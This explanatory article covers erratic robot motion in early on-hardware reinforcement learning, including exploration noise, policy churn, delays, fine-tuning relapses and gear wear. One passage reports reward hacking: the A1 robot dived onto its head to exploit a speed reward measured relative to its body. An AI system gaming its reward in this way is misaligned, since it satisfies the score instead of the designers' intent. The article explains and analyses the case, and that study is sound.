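# Erratic behaviour of robots in the early stages of reinforcement learning on physical hardware

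## How a robot learns by trial and error on its own hardware

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task by trying actions and receiving a numerical score, the reward, for the results. Nobody tells it which action was correct. Roboticists use the method to produce controllers for walking, grasping and driving, often when writing a controller by hand would be slow or nobody knows the best solution in advance. When the learner is a physical robot, every trial moves a real body, and the first movements tend to be erratic because the robot has no experience of their effects. A legged robot may twitch its legs, lurch and topple. Unlike a fall in a simulator, each of these falls wears the machine, and someone or something has to stand it up again.

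### One control step of a walking robot

In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) trained a four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, to walk without using simulated experience. The robot repeated the same short cycle 20 times a second.

The cycle begins when the control software collects the state, a list of numbers that describes the robot's situation: the tilt of the body, how fast it turns and travels, the angle and speed of each of the twelve joints, which feet touch the ground, and the previous action. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) explains that the state in principle also includes the part of the surrounding world that the robot is meant to control. A robot must infer whatever its sensors do not measure directly. The A1 learned without a camera, so it could detect soft ground only through the effect on its legs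 and body.

The policy is the rule that turns the state into an action. Here it is a neural network that outputs twelve target angles, one for each joint. Smith and colleagues limited each target to within 0.2 or 0.4 radians (roughly 11 or 23 degrees) of a default posture, depending on the joint. In their simulated tests, the learner made no progress without that limit.

A simpler controller converts each target into a motor command. It computes the torque τ, the turning force at the joint, as

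τ = Kp (q* − q) − Kd q̇

where q* is the target angle, q the measured angle, q̇ the speed of the joint, and Kp and Kd are fixed gains. The first term pulls the joint towards its target like a spring, and the second damps the motion. Controllers at this level typically run at about 200 to 1,000 cycles a second, according to Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2026), in *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*, a review of the field. Since a joint cannot change its angle in an instant, any abrupt move of the target makes the commanded torque jump by Kp times the size of the move.

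After the robot moves, its sensors measure the new state and the software calculates the reward. Smith and colleagues gave 1 point per step when the forward speed was between a target speed and twice that speed, and less outside that range, with a small deduction for turning. Under their formula, a robot gets half a point for standing still and nothing for walking backwards at the target speed, so the score distinguishes better attempts from worse ones long before the robot can walk.

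A single reward is a poor guide to action, because a lunge may earn speed now and end in a fall half a second later. The learner therefore aims at the expected sum of all rewards to come, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes distant rewards count for less. A value function estimates that sum. In the A1's case the estimate, Q(s, a), applies to taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The software repeatedly moves Q(s, a) closer to

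r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ the new state and a′ the policy's next action. It then shifts the policy towards actions with a higher Q. The quantity that Q moves towards contains Q itself, so at the outset the network learns partly from its own untested guesses. Between one action and the next, a gap of 0.05 seconds, the A1's laptop made 20 updates to the value function and one to the policy. Other robots run on other clocks: Mahmood, Korenkevych and colleagues (2018), in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms on Real-World Robots*, left 40 to 150 milliseconds between actions.

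The updates can only improve on what the robot has tried. Exploration means trying actions that the learner does not currently rate best, to find out what they do. A common way to explore is to add random variation, called exploration noise, to the policy's actions. In the A1 experiments, the software drew every action at random from the permitted range for about the first minute, or 1,000 steps. An attempt ended whenever the body tilted by more than 30 degrees. A separate, previously learned controller then performed the reset, returning the robot to a posture from which it could try again.

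### From scratch, in simulation, or both

Researchers have used reinforcement learning on real robots since the early 1990s, when they applied it to a wheeled robot and to inserting a peg into a hole (Raffin, 2025, *Enabling Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots*). In 2004, one group tuned the walking gait of Sony's robot dog AIBO on the robot itself, and another trained a controller for a two-legged walker whose mechanical design let it walk even with the controller switched off. Those learners worked with motions or bodies that engineers had already made nearly right. The neural networks of the 2010s had far less built in and needed far more data, so much of the field moved to simulation.

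Roboticists now choose between three procedures. In training from scratch on hardware, they start with an untrained policy on the physical robot, as Smith and colleagues did. In simulation followed by transfer, engineers model the robot's physics in software, let thousands of simulated copies practise in parallel, and install the finished policy on the real robot, usually with no further learning. To help the policy work on the real robot, they measure the robot's properties and copy them into the model. They also often vary friction, mass and similar quantities at random during training, which is called domain randomisation. In fine-tuning, they train a policy in simulation and continue its training on the real robot. On-hardware training includes both fine-tuning and training from scratch, since in both the robot learns from its own physical experience.

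In 2026, legged robots usually learn in simulation, and what they learn is then transferred to the physical machine. Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *STRIDE*, call this the standard approach to legged locomotion. Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026), of the humanoid manufacturer Apptronik and the University of Texas, call it the "current dominant paradigm" in *Too Much of a Good Thing*. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) reports that most current work on two-legged walking uses it. These specialists agree about their own field, though none of them bases the description on a count. In robotics more widely, learning on the physical machine remains "far from being the standard practice", according to As, Tirumala and colleagues (2026) in *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots*. They observe that most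 systems learn either in a simulator or from a fixed set of recorded demonstrations.

Simulated robots are just as clumsy at the start. Morgenstein and colleagues report that random joint targets make lighter simulated humanoids stutter at high frequency early in training, and that the stutter soon turns into quick steps. A physical robot skips this phase if it starts with a trained policy.

### Why anyone trains on hardware

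The main reason to train a robot on its own hardware is that simulators leave out many physical effects. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) catalogues them. Real materials deform when they touch, friction changes with sliding speed, and a contact can alternate between sticking and slipping, but simulators commonly model only contact at points with simplified friction. Parts wear, which alters stiffness and play in the joints. Heat changes how motors, sensors and batteries perform. A battery's voltage drops under load and with age, which lowers the motors' maximum torque, and simulators rarely model batteries. Motors respond late, have dead zones, and run on manufacturers' firmware that often cannot be inspected. A robot that learns from its own motion has all of these effects in its data, so nobody has to write equations for them.

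As and colleagues ran experiments on a robot arm, a quadruped and a remote-controlled race car. After training in simulation, the arm could find a cube and move to it, but the real arm often failed to grasp and lift it, partly because the simulator misrepresented the contact between gripper and cube. The car parked correctly in simulation but often overshot its goal on a real floor. Further training on the hardware improved the performance of both.

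Some machines and surroundings are impractical to model. Raffin worked with a robot neck driven by tendons and a quadruped with springs between its motors and joints. Such elastic bodies store energy and tolerate knocks, but they are hard to model accurately. Smith and colleagues had the A1 learn to walk on a memory-foam mattress and on a layer of bark about a foot deep, which covered the lower half of its legs. An accurate simulator of bark would rarely be worth building for a single gait.

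Aljalbout and colleagues stress that a policy can transfer from an imperfect simulator to a real robot if it tolerates the differences between them. Domain randomisation is meant to produce that tolerance, but Frey and colleagues note that the resulting behaviour is an average solution, not fitted to any particular robot or place. The case for training on hardware is therefore strongest where contact or elasticity dominates the task, or where average behaviour is not good enough.

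### How much robot time it takes

Reported times for training directly on a robot are more modest than the usual objection to it suggests. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this objection, that learning needs too many trials to be practical on a robot.

| Task | Starting point | Time on the robot | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
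| A1 quadruped walks forward | From scratch | About 20 minutes | Smith and colleagues |
| Minitaur, a simpler quadruped, walks forward | From scratch | About 2 hours | Earlier work tabulated by Smith and colleagues |
| Arm opens a door or stacks Lego blocks | From scratch | 2 to 4 hours | Ibarz and colleagues |
| Arm or single motor reaches a target; wheeled base drives forward | From scratch | 45 minutes to 4 hours per run | Mahmood and colleagues |
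| Arm grasps and lifts a cube, guided by a camera | Fine-tuning | About 10 minutes | As and colleagues |

The rows are only roughly comparable because Mahmood and colleagues fixed the length of their runs in advance, while most of the other figures are the time until the skill worked.

Training in simulation can use far more experience. Smith and colleagues cite a policy for the same A1 robot that used 1.2 billion samples, about four and a half months of experience, and a robot hand that needed 13,000 years of simulated practice to manipulate a Rubik's cube. The A1's months of simulated experience produced a single controller for many terrains, whereas twenty minutes of training on hardware produced a gait for one kind of ground, and the robot learned again on each new surface. The objection therefore holds for broad skills but not for narrow ones.

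### The early stage and its look-alikes

The early stage is the part of training before the policy performs the task reliably. A new early stage begins when the task or the body changes enough that the old skill no longer works. On firm ground, the A1 mostly shuffled and edged backwards after the minute of random actions. By about five minutes it was inching forward unsteadily, and by about ten it took fairly large steps but could not keep its balance. After about fifteen it settled on a more cautious gait that kept it upright.

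Researchers have to choose a threshold of reliability to decide where the early stage ends. Bohlinger and Peters, who trained simulated humanoids under conditions meant to resemble a single real robot, counted a robot as walking once it stayed up for an average of 500 of the 600 steps in an attempt and averaged at least 0.4 metres per second, in three successive windows of 1,000 steps. In the runs that reached this threshold, 99% of falls came before it, which suggests that it marks a real change in behaviour. The exact share may not carry over to a physical humanoid, because the result comes only from simulation with noise-free sensors.

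Fine-tuning shortens the early stage, but a robot may still go through it. As and colleagues found that continued training can destroy a skill learned in simulation. A value function fitted to the simulator overestimates the value of some actions on the real robot. The policy shifts towards those actions, which leads the robot into situations where the estimates are even less accurate.

Other faults can look much the same to an onlooker. The simplest is a broken part. One of the two small wheeled robots used by Mahmood and colleagues had two wall sensors stuck at zero, which practice would not have repaired. A lost connection also causes odd motion that doesn't come from the policy. When messages to a robot stop arriving, a safety routine may bring it gradually to a halt. Aljalbout and colleagues list freezing and jerky fallback movements among the symptoms of communication delays.

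A finished policy can also fail in a state its training did not prepare it for. *Hiking in the Wild* (2026) shows a humanoid that slips and falls after stepping on the edge of a stair. With one version of its policy, trained without a penalty for stepping on edges, the robot got down simulated stairs in 99.8% of attempts but real ones in only 6 of 10. The robot was no longer learning or exploring, and it fell while doing what had worked in training.

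Early erratic behaviour is hardest to distinguish from a policy that exploits a badly written reward, since such a policy can also appear while the robot is still learning. In early trials, Smith and colleagues rewarded forward speed measured relative to the robot's own body, and the A1 began diving onto its head because pitching nose-down registered as fast forward motion. More practice would have reinforced the dive, whereas early stumbling fades as the policy improves. The researchers instead changed the reward to count only speed parallel to the ground.

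## Why a robot moves erratically at the start of learning

A learning robot can be unpredictable in three senses, which are easy to confuse. Its next action may be random, because the software draws part of it from a random-number generator. Its policy may have changed since the previous attempt, so that the same posture now leads to a different movement. Or nobody may know what an action will do, because this robot has never tried it on this floor. An engineer can switch off the random draws and pause the policy updates, but finding out what an untried action does requires trying it or modelling it well.

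A robot's movements can look erratic even when its software is following a sequence of random numbers that an engineer could replay. Mahmood and colleagues repeated learning runs on five physical tasks, using settings that would have given identical results in simulation. On four of the tasks, the hardware added too little variation to change the course of learning much. The exception was the task of driving a wheeled robot forward in an enclosure, where the robot's position diverged from run to run.

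### Random actions and untrained networks

Many robots start with random actions that do not come from the policy. A learner that reuses stored experience needs varied examples before its first update, and programmers usually collect them by drawing actions uniformly from the permitted range. The A1 spent its first minute on this warm-up, taking 1,000 random steps. *Fade to... Red?* (López and Cruz, 2026), a simulation study of exploration noise for robot arms and hands, used the same number, and the Open Ant, a small four-legged research robot, spends about four minutes this way. During a warm-up, nothing the robot senses affects what it does, so a leg swings to one end of its range and back whether the robot is standing or lying on its side.

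The policy then takes over, with a network that has learned almost nothing. Most of the visible shaking comes from random noise that the software adds to the network's output, which usually varies little on its own. *Autoregressive Policies for Continuous Control Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korenkevych, Mahmood and colleagues, 2019) describes exploration with a randomly initialised policy as essentially white noise around a mean of zero, in which each random value is independent of the one before. The paper also notes that the network's mean output typically changes smoothly from one state to the next. If an action of zero stands for the default posture, a new network without noise would leave the robot more or less still in that posture.

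### Independent noise at every step

The usual way to add it is

a(t) = μ(s(t)) + ε(t)

where μ(s(t)) is the policy's output in state s(t), and ε(t) is a fresh draw from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020), in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, call this the de facto standard for learning robot skills with deep networks. Because the draws are independent, a push of +0.3 is as likely to precede a push of −0.3 as another +0.3. A small σ makes the jumps smaller but no less abrupt.

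To put a number on the abruptness, Raffin and colleagues define the continuity cost:

C = 100 · E[((a(t+1) − a(t)) / Δmax)²]

Here E is the average over time and Δmax is the largest jump that the action limits allow. The value is 0 for a constant action and 100 for an action that jumps from one limit to the other at every step.

When actions range from −1 to 1, Δmax is 2. If the actions have variance σ² and each has a correlation ρ with the one before, the average squared jump is 2σ²(1 − ρ), and the formula reduces to C = 50σ²(1 − ρ). Uniform random actions have a variance of 1/3 and no correlation, so C is 50/3, or about 16.7. For a constant action with independent noise of standard deviation 0.2, C is 50 × 0.04 = 2. If noise of the same size has a correlation of 0.9 from step to step, C falls to 0.2. The square root of C/100 gives a typical jump as a share of the full range.

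| Actions between −1 and 1 | Continuity cost | Typical jump, as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0% |
| Constant plus noise of 0.2, correlation 0.9 | 0.2 | 4% |
| Constant plus independent noise of 0.2 | 2 | 14% |
| Uniform random | 16.7 | 41% |
| From limit to limit at every step | 100 | 100% |

The robot may still move erratically after the warm-up ends. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm used in many on-hardware experiments, adds noise to the policy's output and passes the sum through the tanh function, which squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. López and Cruz represent an untrained SAC policy by an output of zero and noise with a standard deviation of 1. After squeezing, these actions have a variance of about 0.39, which gives a continuity cost of about 20. This is higher than for uniform random actions because tanh pushes large values towards the limits of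 the range.

A jump in the command causes a jump in torque. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured stiffness of 18.6 newton-metres per radian for one of the robot's motors and a knee range of 20 degrees. At that stiffness, a jump of 41% of the range corresponds to a torque command of about 2.7 newton-metres at once, compared with an estimated requirement of about 0.66 newton-metres at the knee to hold up the body when two legs carry the weight.

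### Why fast noise shakes the robot but explores little

A robot's body has mass and its motors take time to respond, so it follows slow changes in a command and smooths out fast ones. In engineering terms, it acts as a low-pass filter. Raffin and colleagues point out that successive random changes to the command may therefore cancel each other out, particularly at high control rates.

Suppose a wheeled base perfectly follows random speed commands, drawn from noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres per second. If the software draws one value and holds it for a second, the base typically moves 20 centimetres. If it draws 20 values in that second, most of the movement cancels and the base typically ends 4.5 centimetres from where it began. At 200 draws a second, the distance shrinks to 1.4 centimetres, but the motors receive ten times as many jumps, each as large as before. The continuity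 cost stays the same because it is an average per step. Korenkevych and colleagues write that white noise at a high action rate ends up "effectively locking the robot in place".

López and Cruz illustrated the same thing with a simulated Fetch arm, which they drove with noise alone for 100 attempts of 50 steps. The gripper's greatest distance from its starting point averaged 24.5 centimetres under white noise and 61.4 centimetres under red noise, in which slow variations dominate. Commands also changed much more gently under red noise. López and Cruz's measure of jerk, based on how sharply the sequence of actions bends from step to step, was 2.35 under white noise and 0.12 under red.

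Distance matters because a learner cannot improve on movements it has never made. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that correlated noise helps in simulated environments with momentum, where a heavy object moves appreciably only after several similar actions in a row. Korenkevych and colleagues give a simple recipe for such noise:

X(t) = αX(t−1) + √(1 − α²) ε(t)

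where ε(t) is white noise of standard deviation 1 and α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the result is white noise, and as α approaches 1 it becomes a constant. The square root keeps the overall size of X the same throughout. With α = 0.9, the continuity cost is a tenth of that of white noise, and over long stretches the pushes carry the wheeled base about four times as far.

Strongly correlated noise moves a robot more smoothly and over a greater range, but López and Cruz caution that it can drive the robot into the boundaries of its workspace. White noise shakes the robot but tends to keep it near its starting posture, so smoother motion is not necessarily safer.

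### Why removing the noise is not enough

Leaving out independent noise reduces the shaking but does not eliminate it. Raffin and colleagues tested this with SAC on four simulated running and hopping robots, with ten runs of a million steps for each. Depending on the robot, the continuity cost during training was between 3.6 and 5.1 with independent noise and between 1.8 and 2.6 without noise. They updated the policy only at the end of each attempt, so policy changes in mid-stride cannot explain the remainder. Some of it comes from locomotion itself, since no robot runs on a constant command. The learners without noise also scored lower on three of the four robots. A study of the walking robot Leo found that a learner without added noise still wears the robot's gears.

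Errors in the value function also cause abrupt actions. Suppose a motor can receive two opposite commands with true values of 1.00 and 0.99, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between the two estimates then has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.1 × √2, or about 0.14. It has the wrong sign about 47% of the time, so the learner picks the worse command almost as often as the better one.

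Each wrong choice lowers the value by only 0.01, but it has a much larger effect on the motion. If the errors are independent from one state to the next, the learner switches commands in about half of all steps. With the two commands at −1 and 1, the continuity cost is about 50, three times that of uniform random actions, even without added noise. If the true values were 1.00 and 0.70 instead, the same errors would lead to the wrong command only about 2% of the time. The learner therefore switches most often when the two commands are close in value.

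Real networks are less extreme than this example because they make similar errors in similar states. A choice therefore tends to persist until the two estimates cross. SAC softens the effect further by training a separate policy network that shifts its output gradually towards higher estimated values. The example applies most directly to algorithms that choose from a fixed list of actions. One of the two algorithms that Lupu and colleagues ran on the Open Ant chose among eight ready-made leg movements, each half a second long, so each switch changed half a second of motion.

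A high control rate makes near-ties more common because each action has less time to change the robot's future. An action that lasts 0.005 seconds changes it about a tenth as much as one that lasts 0.05 seconds. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) shows that, as the time step approaches zero, the value of taking a particular action approaches the value of the state itself, so every action looks equally good. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this makes the estimates more vulnerable to noise and approximation error. In the example with two commands, a control rate ten times higher would cut the true gap from 0.01 to about 0.001. If the errors stayed the same size, the learner would choose almost at random and be wrong 49.7% of the time.

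Near-ties cause jitter outside reinforcement learning too. *LP-MPPI* (2025) concerns a controller that repeatedly samples random sequences of actions, predicts their results and favours the sequences that score best. Most robots filter out high-frequency noise, so a jittery sequence and a smooth one can have similar predicted scores. The controller may then change its choice often, which makes the real robot jitter.

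### A policy that changes between one action and the next

Even a policy without noise is hard to predict if the software keeps changing it. The A1's software updated the policy after every action, so the robot almost never used exactly the same policy twice.

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, trained two learners on Atari video games and measured the share of states in which each update changed the highest-rated action. The share averaged about 9% for one learner and 6% for the other. By contrast, in an informal survey of more than 50 practitioners, the median guess was that a change in 10% of states would take 1,000 updates. These changes were most frequent early in training, but each update still changed the highest-rated action in about 5% of states after the score had stopped improving.

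A neural network uses the same parameters for every state, so when the software updates the network on a small batch of stored experiences, its outputs for other states change too. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how unintended changes in the value function cause further changes in the policy, and vice versa, as the software alternates between updating the two.

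Near-ties between actions also contribute to churn. Churn fell substantially when Schaul and colleagues used an algorithm that widens the gap between the best action and the rest, and dramatically when they replaced the deep network with a linear one. Holding the training data fixed made little difference, so the learner's changing experience is not the main cause.

The Atari percentages do not apply to robots. An Atari learner chooses among at most 18 joystick actions, so any change in its choice produces a different action, whereas a change in a robot's policy may shift a joint target by only a fraction of a degree. The mechanism is the same, because robot learners also use deep networks and small batches.

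Churn is also a form of exploration. Schaul and colleagues found that learners could do well in many games without any random actions, apparently because the changing policy supplied enough variety. When they removed both the random actions and the rapid policy changes, performance often collapsed. Roboticists can keep some of this variety and still hold the policy fixed while the robot moves by updating the networks only between attempts, as Raffin and colleagues and López and Cruz did. The robot may then begin each attempt with a noticeably different policy, so a person who has just watched it cannot be sure what it will do next.

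### Acting on late information

A delay between sensing and acting can turn a sensible correction into an oscillation. For example, suppose a joint is one unit from its target and its controller always commands a correction equal to the measured error. If the measurement is current, the error disappears in one step. If the measurement is one step old, the controller keeps correcting errors that have already changed, so the errors run 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1 and repeat indefinitely. A trained policy can compensate by making smaller corrections, but a policy at the start of training has not yet learned how long the delay is.

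Delays also make learning harder. Reinforcement learning assumes that the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action, and Raffin and colleagues note that communication delays break this assumption. Two identical sensor readings can lead to different results if an earlier command is still taking effect in one case. To address this, the researchers gave the policy the previous observation and the last action as well as the current readings.

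The computer can alter the delay between a motor command and the next sensor reading. Lupu and colleagues kept the interval between the Open Ant's actions fixed, but this delay still depended on how long the software took to compute the next action, and learning performance varied with the computer they used. The cheaper of two motor types also responded one control step late. Mahmood and colleagues had already found, in work with an industrial arm, that learning was highly sensitive to delays and to the time between actions. These findings link delay to poorer learning, but how much of the early shaking it causes remains unmeasured.

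### Rewards for randomness and novelty

Some algorithms make randomness part of the goal. SAC maximises the sum over time of

r + αH

where r is the ordinary reward, H is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how widely it spreads its actions, and α sets the exchange rate between the two. This α is unrelated to the one in the noise recipe. The bonus keeps the learner from settling too soon on the first behaviour that earns anything. Early in training, when the value function cannot yet tell good actions from bad, it also favours broad, random motion.

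On the Open Ant, the entropy bonus can easily outweigh the task reward. The reward at each step is the distance the robot advances in metres, so walking at 10 centimetres per second with 0.12 seconds between actions earns 0.012 per step. Doubling the standard deviation of a normal distribution adds 0.69 to its entropy, or about 5.5 across the robot's eight motors, before accounting for the squeezing that keeps actions within their limits. Unless α is below roughly 0.002, the robot gains more by doubling these standard deviations than by walking. Lupu and colleagues found that the robot learned poorly on the hardware with the unscaled reward, but consistently when they multiplied the reward by 100.

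Current versions of SAC adjust α automatically to hold the entropy near a chosen target. López and Cruz used a common target, −1 for each dimension of the action. That is the entropy of a policy that draws its actions uniformly from 18% of the permitted range. The robot therefore keeps some randomness throughout training, even after it has learned the skill. Researchers usually switch this randomness off to test the policy, which is one reason a robot can look steadier in a demonstration than it did an hour earlier in training.

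Programmers often use "curiosity" to describe rewards for reaching unfamiliar states. These rewards can lead a robot into odd postures and untested contacts, but they do not explain its first twitches. Korenkevych and colleagues observe that a randomly initialised learner has no information about its reward and shows no curiosity until it has done some learning.

### Relapses late in training and during fine-tuning

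A robot that has begun to move well can become erratic again. The Open Ant's reward has occasionally dropped to almost nothing before recovering, and its builders could not identify why. One possible cause is continued churn, which Schaul and colleagues suggest may partly explain why a high-performing network can deteriorate with further training, even on data from a good policy.

Relapses are better documented at the start of fine-tuning, when a value function fitted to the simulator can push the policy towards poor actions. As and colleagues worked out how much of its error a policy update can inherit. By their approximation, the resulting distortion of the policy is at most

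β · c · qᴹ · e

where e is the error of the value function, M the number of value updates before each policy update, and q the largest fraction of the error that survives one value update. The policy's learning rate is β, and c expresses how strongly errors in the value function affect the policy update. If q is 0.9, one value update leaves up to 90% of the error in place, while 20 updates leave at most 12%.

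Their experiments fit this account. On a simulated race car with slightly altered physics, the learner increasingly overestimated its future rewards as its driving deteriorated. On all three of their physical robots, training failed to improve performance when each value update was followed by a policy update, with the same learning rate for both. Training succeeded with 20 value updates per policy update and a lower learning rate for the policy. Because the successful version changed both settings, the comparison on physical robots doesn't show how much each change contributed.

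In most other recent measurements, researchers trained a simulated robot's policy on recorded data and then improved it by trial and error. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) reports that performance typically drops at first and recovers quickly. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025), the score of a simulated one-legged hopper fell drastically at the start, but it later recovered and was above its initial level after a million steps.

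*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) timed the recovery in 24 runs. Half regained their earlier performance within about 12,000 steps, and all did within 38,000. At the A1's rate of 20 actions a second, that would take 10 and 32 minutes, respectively. A physical robot could fall many times in that period, and a fall that breaks a leg would end the recovery.

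Giving the learner a trained value function as well as a trained policy does not necessarily help. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) compared trained and randomly initialised value functions on six robot-manipulation tasks, using the same trained policy with both. The trained value functions did not improve later learning.

Most of these studies track the score, but a low score can come from a robot that stands still or one that thrashes. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026) also examined the motion itself. In one experiment, the learner no longer had its original data but kept training its policy to imitate the actions in its memory, which now held only its own recent attempts. The variety of its actions collapsed. On a task with two cubes, broad exploration shrank to jitter around one place, and the value function then lacked the varied experience it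 needed to improve. Switching off the imitation prevented the initial collapse.

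## How jerky motion wears out the robot, and how smoother exploration helps

A robot that shakes while it learns can break before it has learned anything. Leo, a two-legged robot at Delft University of Technology, learns to walk by first observing a hand-written controller and then improving on it. Without that controller, Leo's gearboxes withstand only about five minutes of learning, according to *Evaluation of physical damage associated with action selection strategies in reinforcement learning* (Koryakovskiy, Vallery and colleagues, 2017), which attributes this to large and rapidly changing motor torques. Raffin lists wear from exploration first among the challenges of learning on real robots. Several mechanisms contribute to this wear, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

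### What a reversal does to a gear

Most robot joints contain a gearbox because electric motors turn faster and with less torque than a joint needs. Engineers leave a small gap, called backlash, between meshing teeth so that the gears do not jam. While the motor pushes in one direction, the same faces of the teeth stay in contact. When the torque reverses, the driving tooth crosses the gap and strikes the tooth on the other side. Each reversal bends the teeth the other way, and repeated bending back and forth can crack metal under loads it would easily survive once.

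Independent exploration noise produces many reversals. If the software draws each command separately and symmetrically around zero, the sign changes in half of all steps, or about ten times a second at the A1's control rate. The load determines how many of these changes reach the gear teeth. A joint that holds up the body has a torque well away from zero, so moderate noise only varies the pressure on one face of the teeth. When a leg swings freely, its joint torques are close to zero, so even small noise can reverse them.

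A reversal can also produce an unusually large torque. Koryakovskiy and colleagues calculate the torque τ from the motor's voltage U as

τ = K (U − K φ̇) / R

where φ̇ is the speed of the joint, R the electrical resistance of the motor's windings, and K a constant that combines the motor's strength with the gear ratio. The term Kφ̇ is the voltage that a turning motor generates against its own supply. At a standstill it is zero, and the torque is proportional to U. When the joint turns as fast as it can without a load, Kφ̇ equals U and the torque vanishes. If the software then flips the voltage to −U, the bracket becomes −2U, and for a moment the torque is twice what the same voltage produces at a standstill. A random command that throws a moving joint into reverse therefore stresses the teeth more than the same command to a joint at rest.

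### Heat, vibration and loose screws

Random pushes heat a robot's motors even when they cancel out in its motion. A motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, but the heat in its windings grows with the square of the current. If a joint needs a steady torque m and exploration noise adds fluctuations with a standard deviation of s, the average heating is proportional to m² + s², so it doubles when s equals m.

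Lupu and colleagues built two versions of the Open Ant, which show how much the choice of motor matters. In their calculation for the standard version, the knee needs 0.66 newton-metres and the motor has a nominal torque of 0.82. By the formula above, fluctuations of up to about 0.49 newton-metres would fit within that margin. However, the paper's parts table and torque calculation name different variants of the knee motor, so the exact margin is uncertain. The cheaper version has plastic-geared motors with a nominal torque of 0.28 newton-metres, but its knees need about 0.54. Carrying the body on two legs therefore produces nearly four times the heat of the nominal load before any noise is added. In early experiments, this version's knee motors repeatedly gave overheating warnings.

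Shaking also affects parts other than the joints. During long learning runs, the Open Ant lost communication with its computer for very short periods. An oscilloscope showed that each dropout coincided with a dip in the supply voltage, and the researchers traced the dips to a plug-in power connector that apparently lost contact under vibration. Wiring the supply directly to the circuit board fixed the problem.

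The four-legged D'Kitty needed regular maintenance for similar reasons. In *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Ahn and colleagues (2020) trained it for about 20 hours, including maintenance, over three days. They rewarded it for varied but predictable movements rather than for a particular task. It took five or six hours to develop a systematic gait, so its early stage was much longer than the A1's. The researchers had to tighten screws and sometimes replace motors, which they blame on random exploration.

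Sharma and colleagues found that they could avoid replacing motors by limiting the power signal to about half of its maximum. According to the torque formula, this halves both the largest torque at a standstill and the spike from a sudden reversal, but it also makes the robot weaker and slower. They mention the limit as practical advice and report no comparison between runs with and without it, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

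### Counting gear damage on a simulated Leo

Koryakovskiy and colleagues quantified the damage to gears in a simulator with a detailed model of the robot Leo's motors, because running the experiment on Leo itself would have kept damaging it. Every 0.033 seconds, the learner chose one of seven voltages between −10.7 and 10.7 volts for each of three joints. The reward favoured fast forward walking that used little energy.

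The last gear in Leo's gearbox has 45 teeth and consists of anodised aluminium. The researchers calculated its fatigue as

J = Σ 1 / (45 · Nₖ)

The sum runs over all re-engagements k during learning. Nₖ is the number of full reversals that a tooth would withstand at the torque of re-engagement k, and the factor of 45 comes from assuming that all teeth share the load equally. The researchers predict a failure when J reaches 1, so the final value of J is roughly the number of gears that the robot would have worn out. For example, if a tooth would fail after 1,000 reversals at some torque, each reversal at that torque adds 1/45,000 to J, and a learner that caused 15 a second would wear out the gear in 50 minutes. Neither falls nor changes in torque that do not cross zero add to J.

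They compared nine ways of choosing actions, with 50 simulated runs of each. Two ideas recur in them. PADA, short for previous action-dependent action, allows only the previous voltage and the levels next to it. The Ornstein-Uhlenbeck (OU) process is a common source of time-correlated noise. At each step it changes the noise n by

n(k) = n(k−1) + θ (μ − n(k−1)) + σ g(k)

where g(k) is a fresh normal draw, σ sets the size of the random push, and θ sets how strongly the noise returns to its mean μ.

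| Method | How it chooses an action | Fatigue J | Minutes to first gear failure | Falls | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Always the highest-rated voltage | 68.7 | 4.4 | 1,984 | 1,908 |
| ε-greedy | Highest-rated, but any voltage at random in 5% of steps | 79.1 | 4.4 | 3,529 | 2,109 |
| PADA | Best of the previous voltage and its two neighbours; one of the three at random in 5% of steps | 1.9 | 339 | 5,099 | 1,824 |
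| PADA-2 | As PADA, but up to two levels away | 4.9 | 73 | 2,962 | 1,930 |
| OU | Highest-rated plus OU noise | 58.3 | 5.2 | 15,919 | 3,501 |
| ε-PADA | Highest-rated, but near the previous voltage at random in 5% of steps | 55.5 | 4.4 | 2,478 | 2,193 |
| ε-OU | Highest-rated, with OU noise in 5% of steps | 63.2 | 4.4 | 2,098 | 2,012 |
| OU-PADA | Best voltage near the previous one, plus OU noise | 2.9 | 378 | 12,435 | 2,811 |
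| AC-OU | Highest-rated, but a random drift from the previous voltage in 5% of steps | 49.7 | 4.4 | 2,348 | 1,951 |

The return is the sum of rewards in an attempt, so a higher value means better walking. The plots show learning over about 30,000 seconds, or just over eight hours. In that time, Leo would have worn out about 79 gears with ε-greedy exploration and about two with PADA.

The greedy learner took no random actions and still wore out about 69 gears. Most of the wear under ε-greedy therefore comes from the learner's non-random actions, which fits the earlier finding that small errors in a value function can make a robot switch between nearly equal commands. Even after training, with exploration switched off, the ε-greedy gait would break a gear in about 12 minutes, while the PADA gait would last about 700 minutes. The ε-greedy policy had learned to walk with a voltage that still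 flipped back and forth at high frequency.

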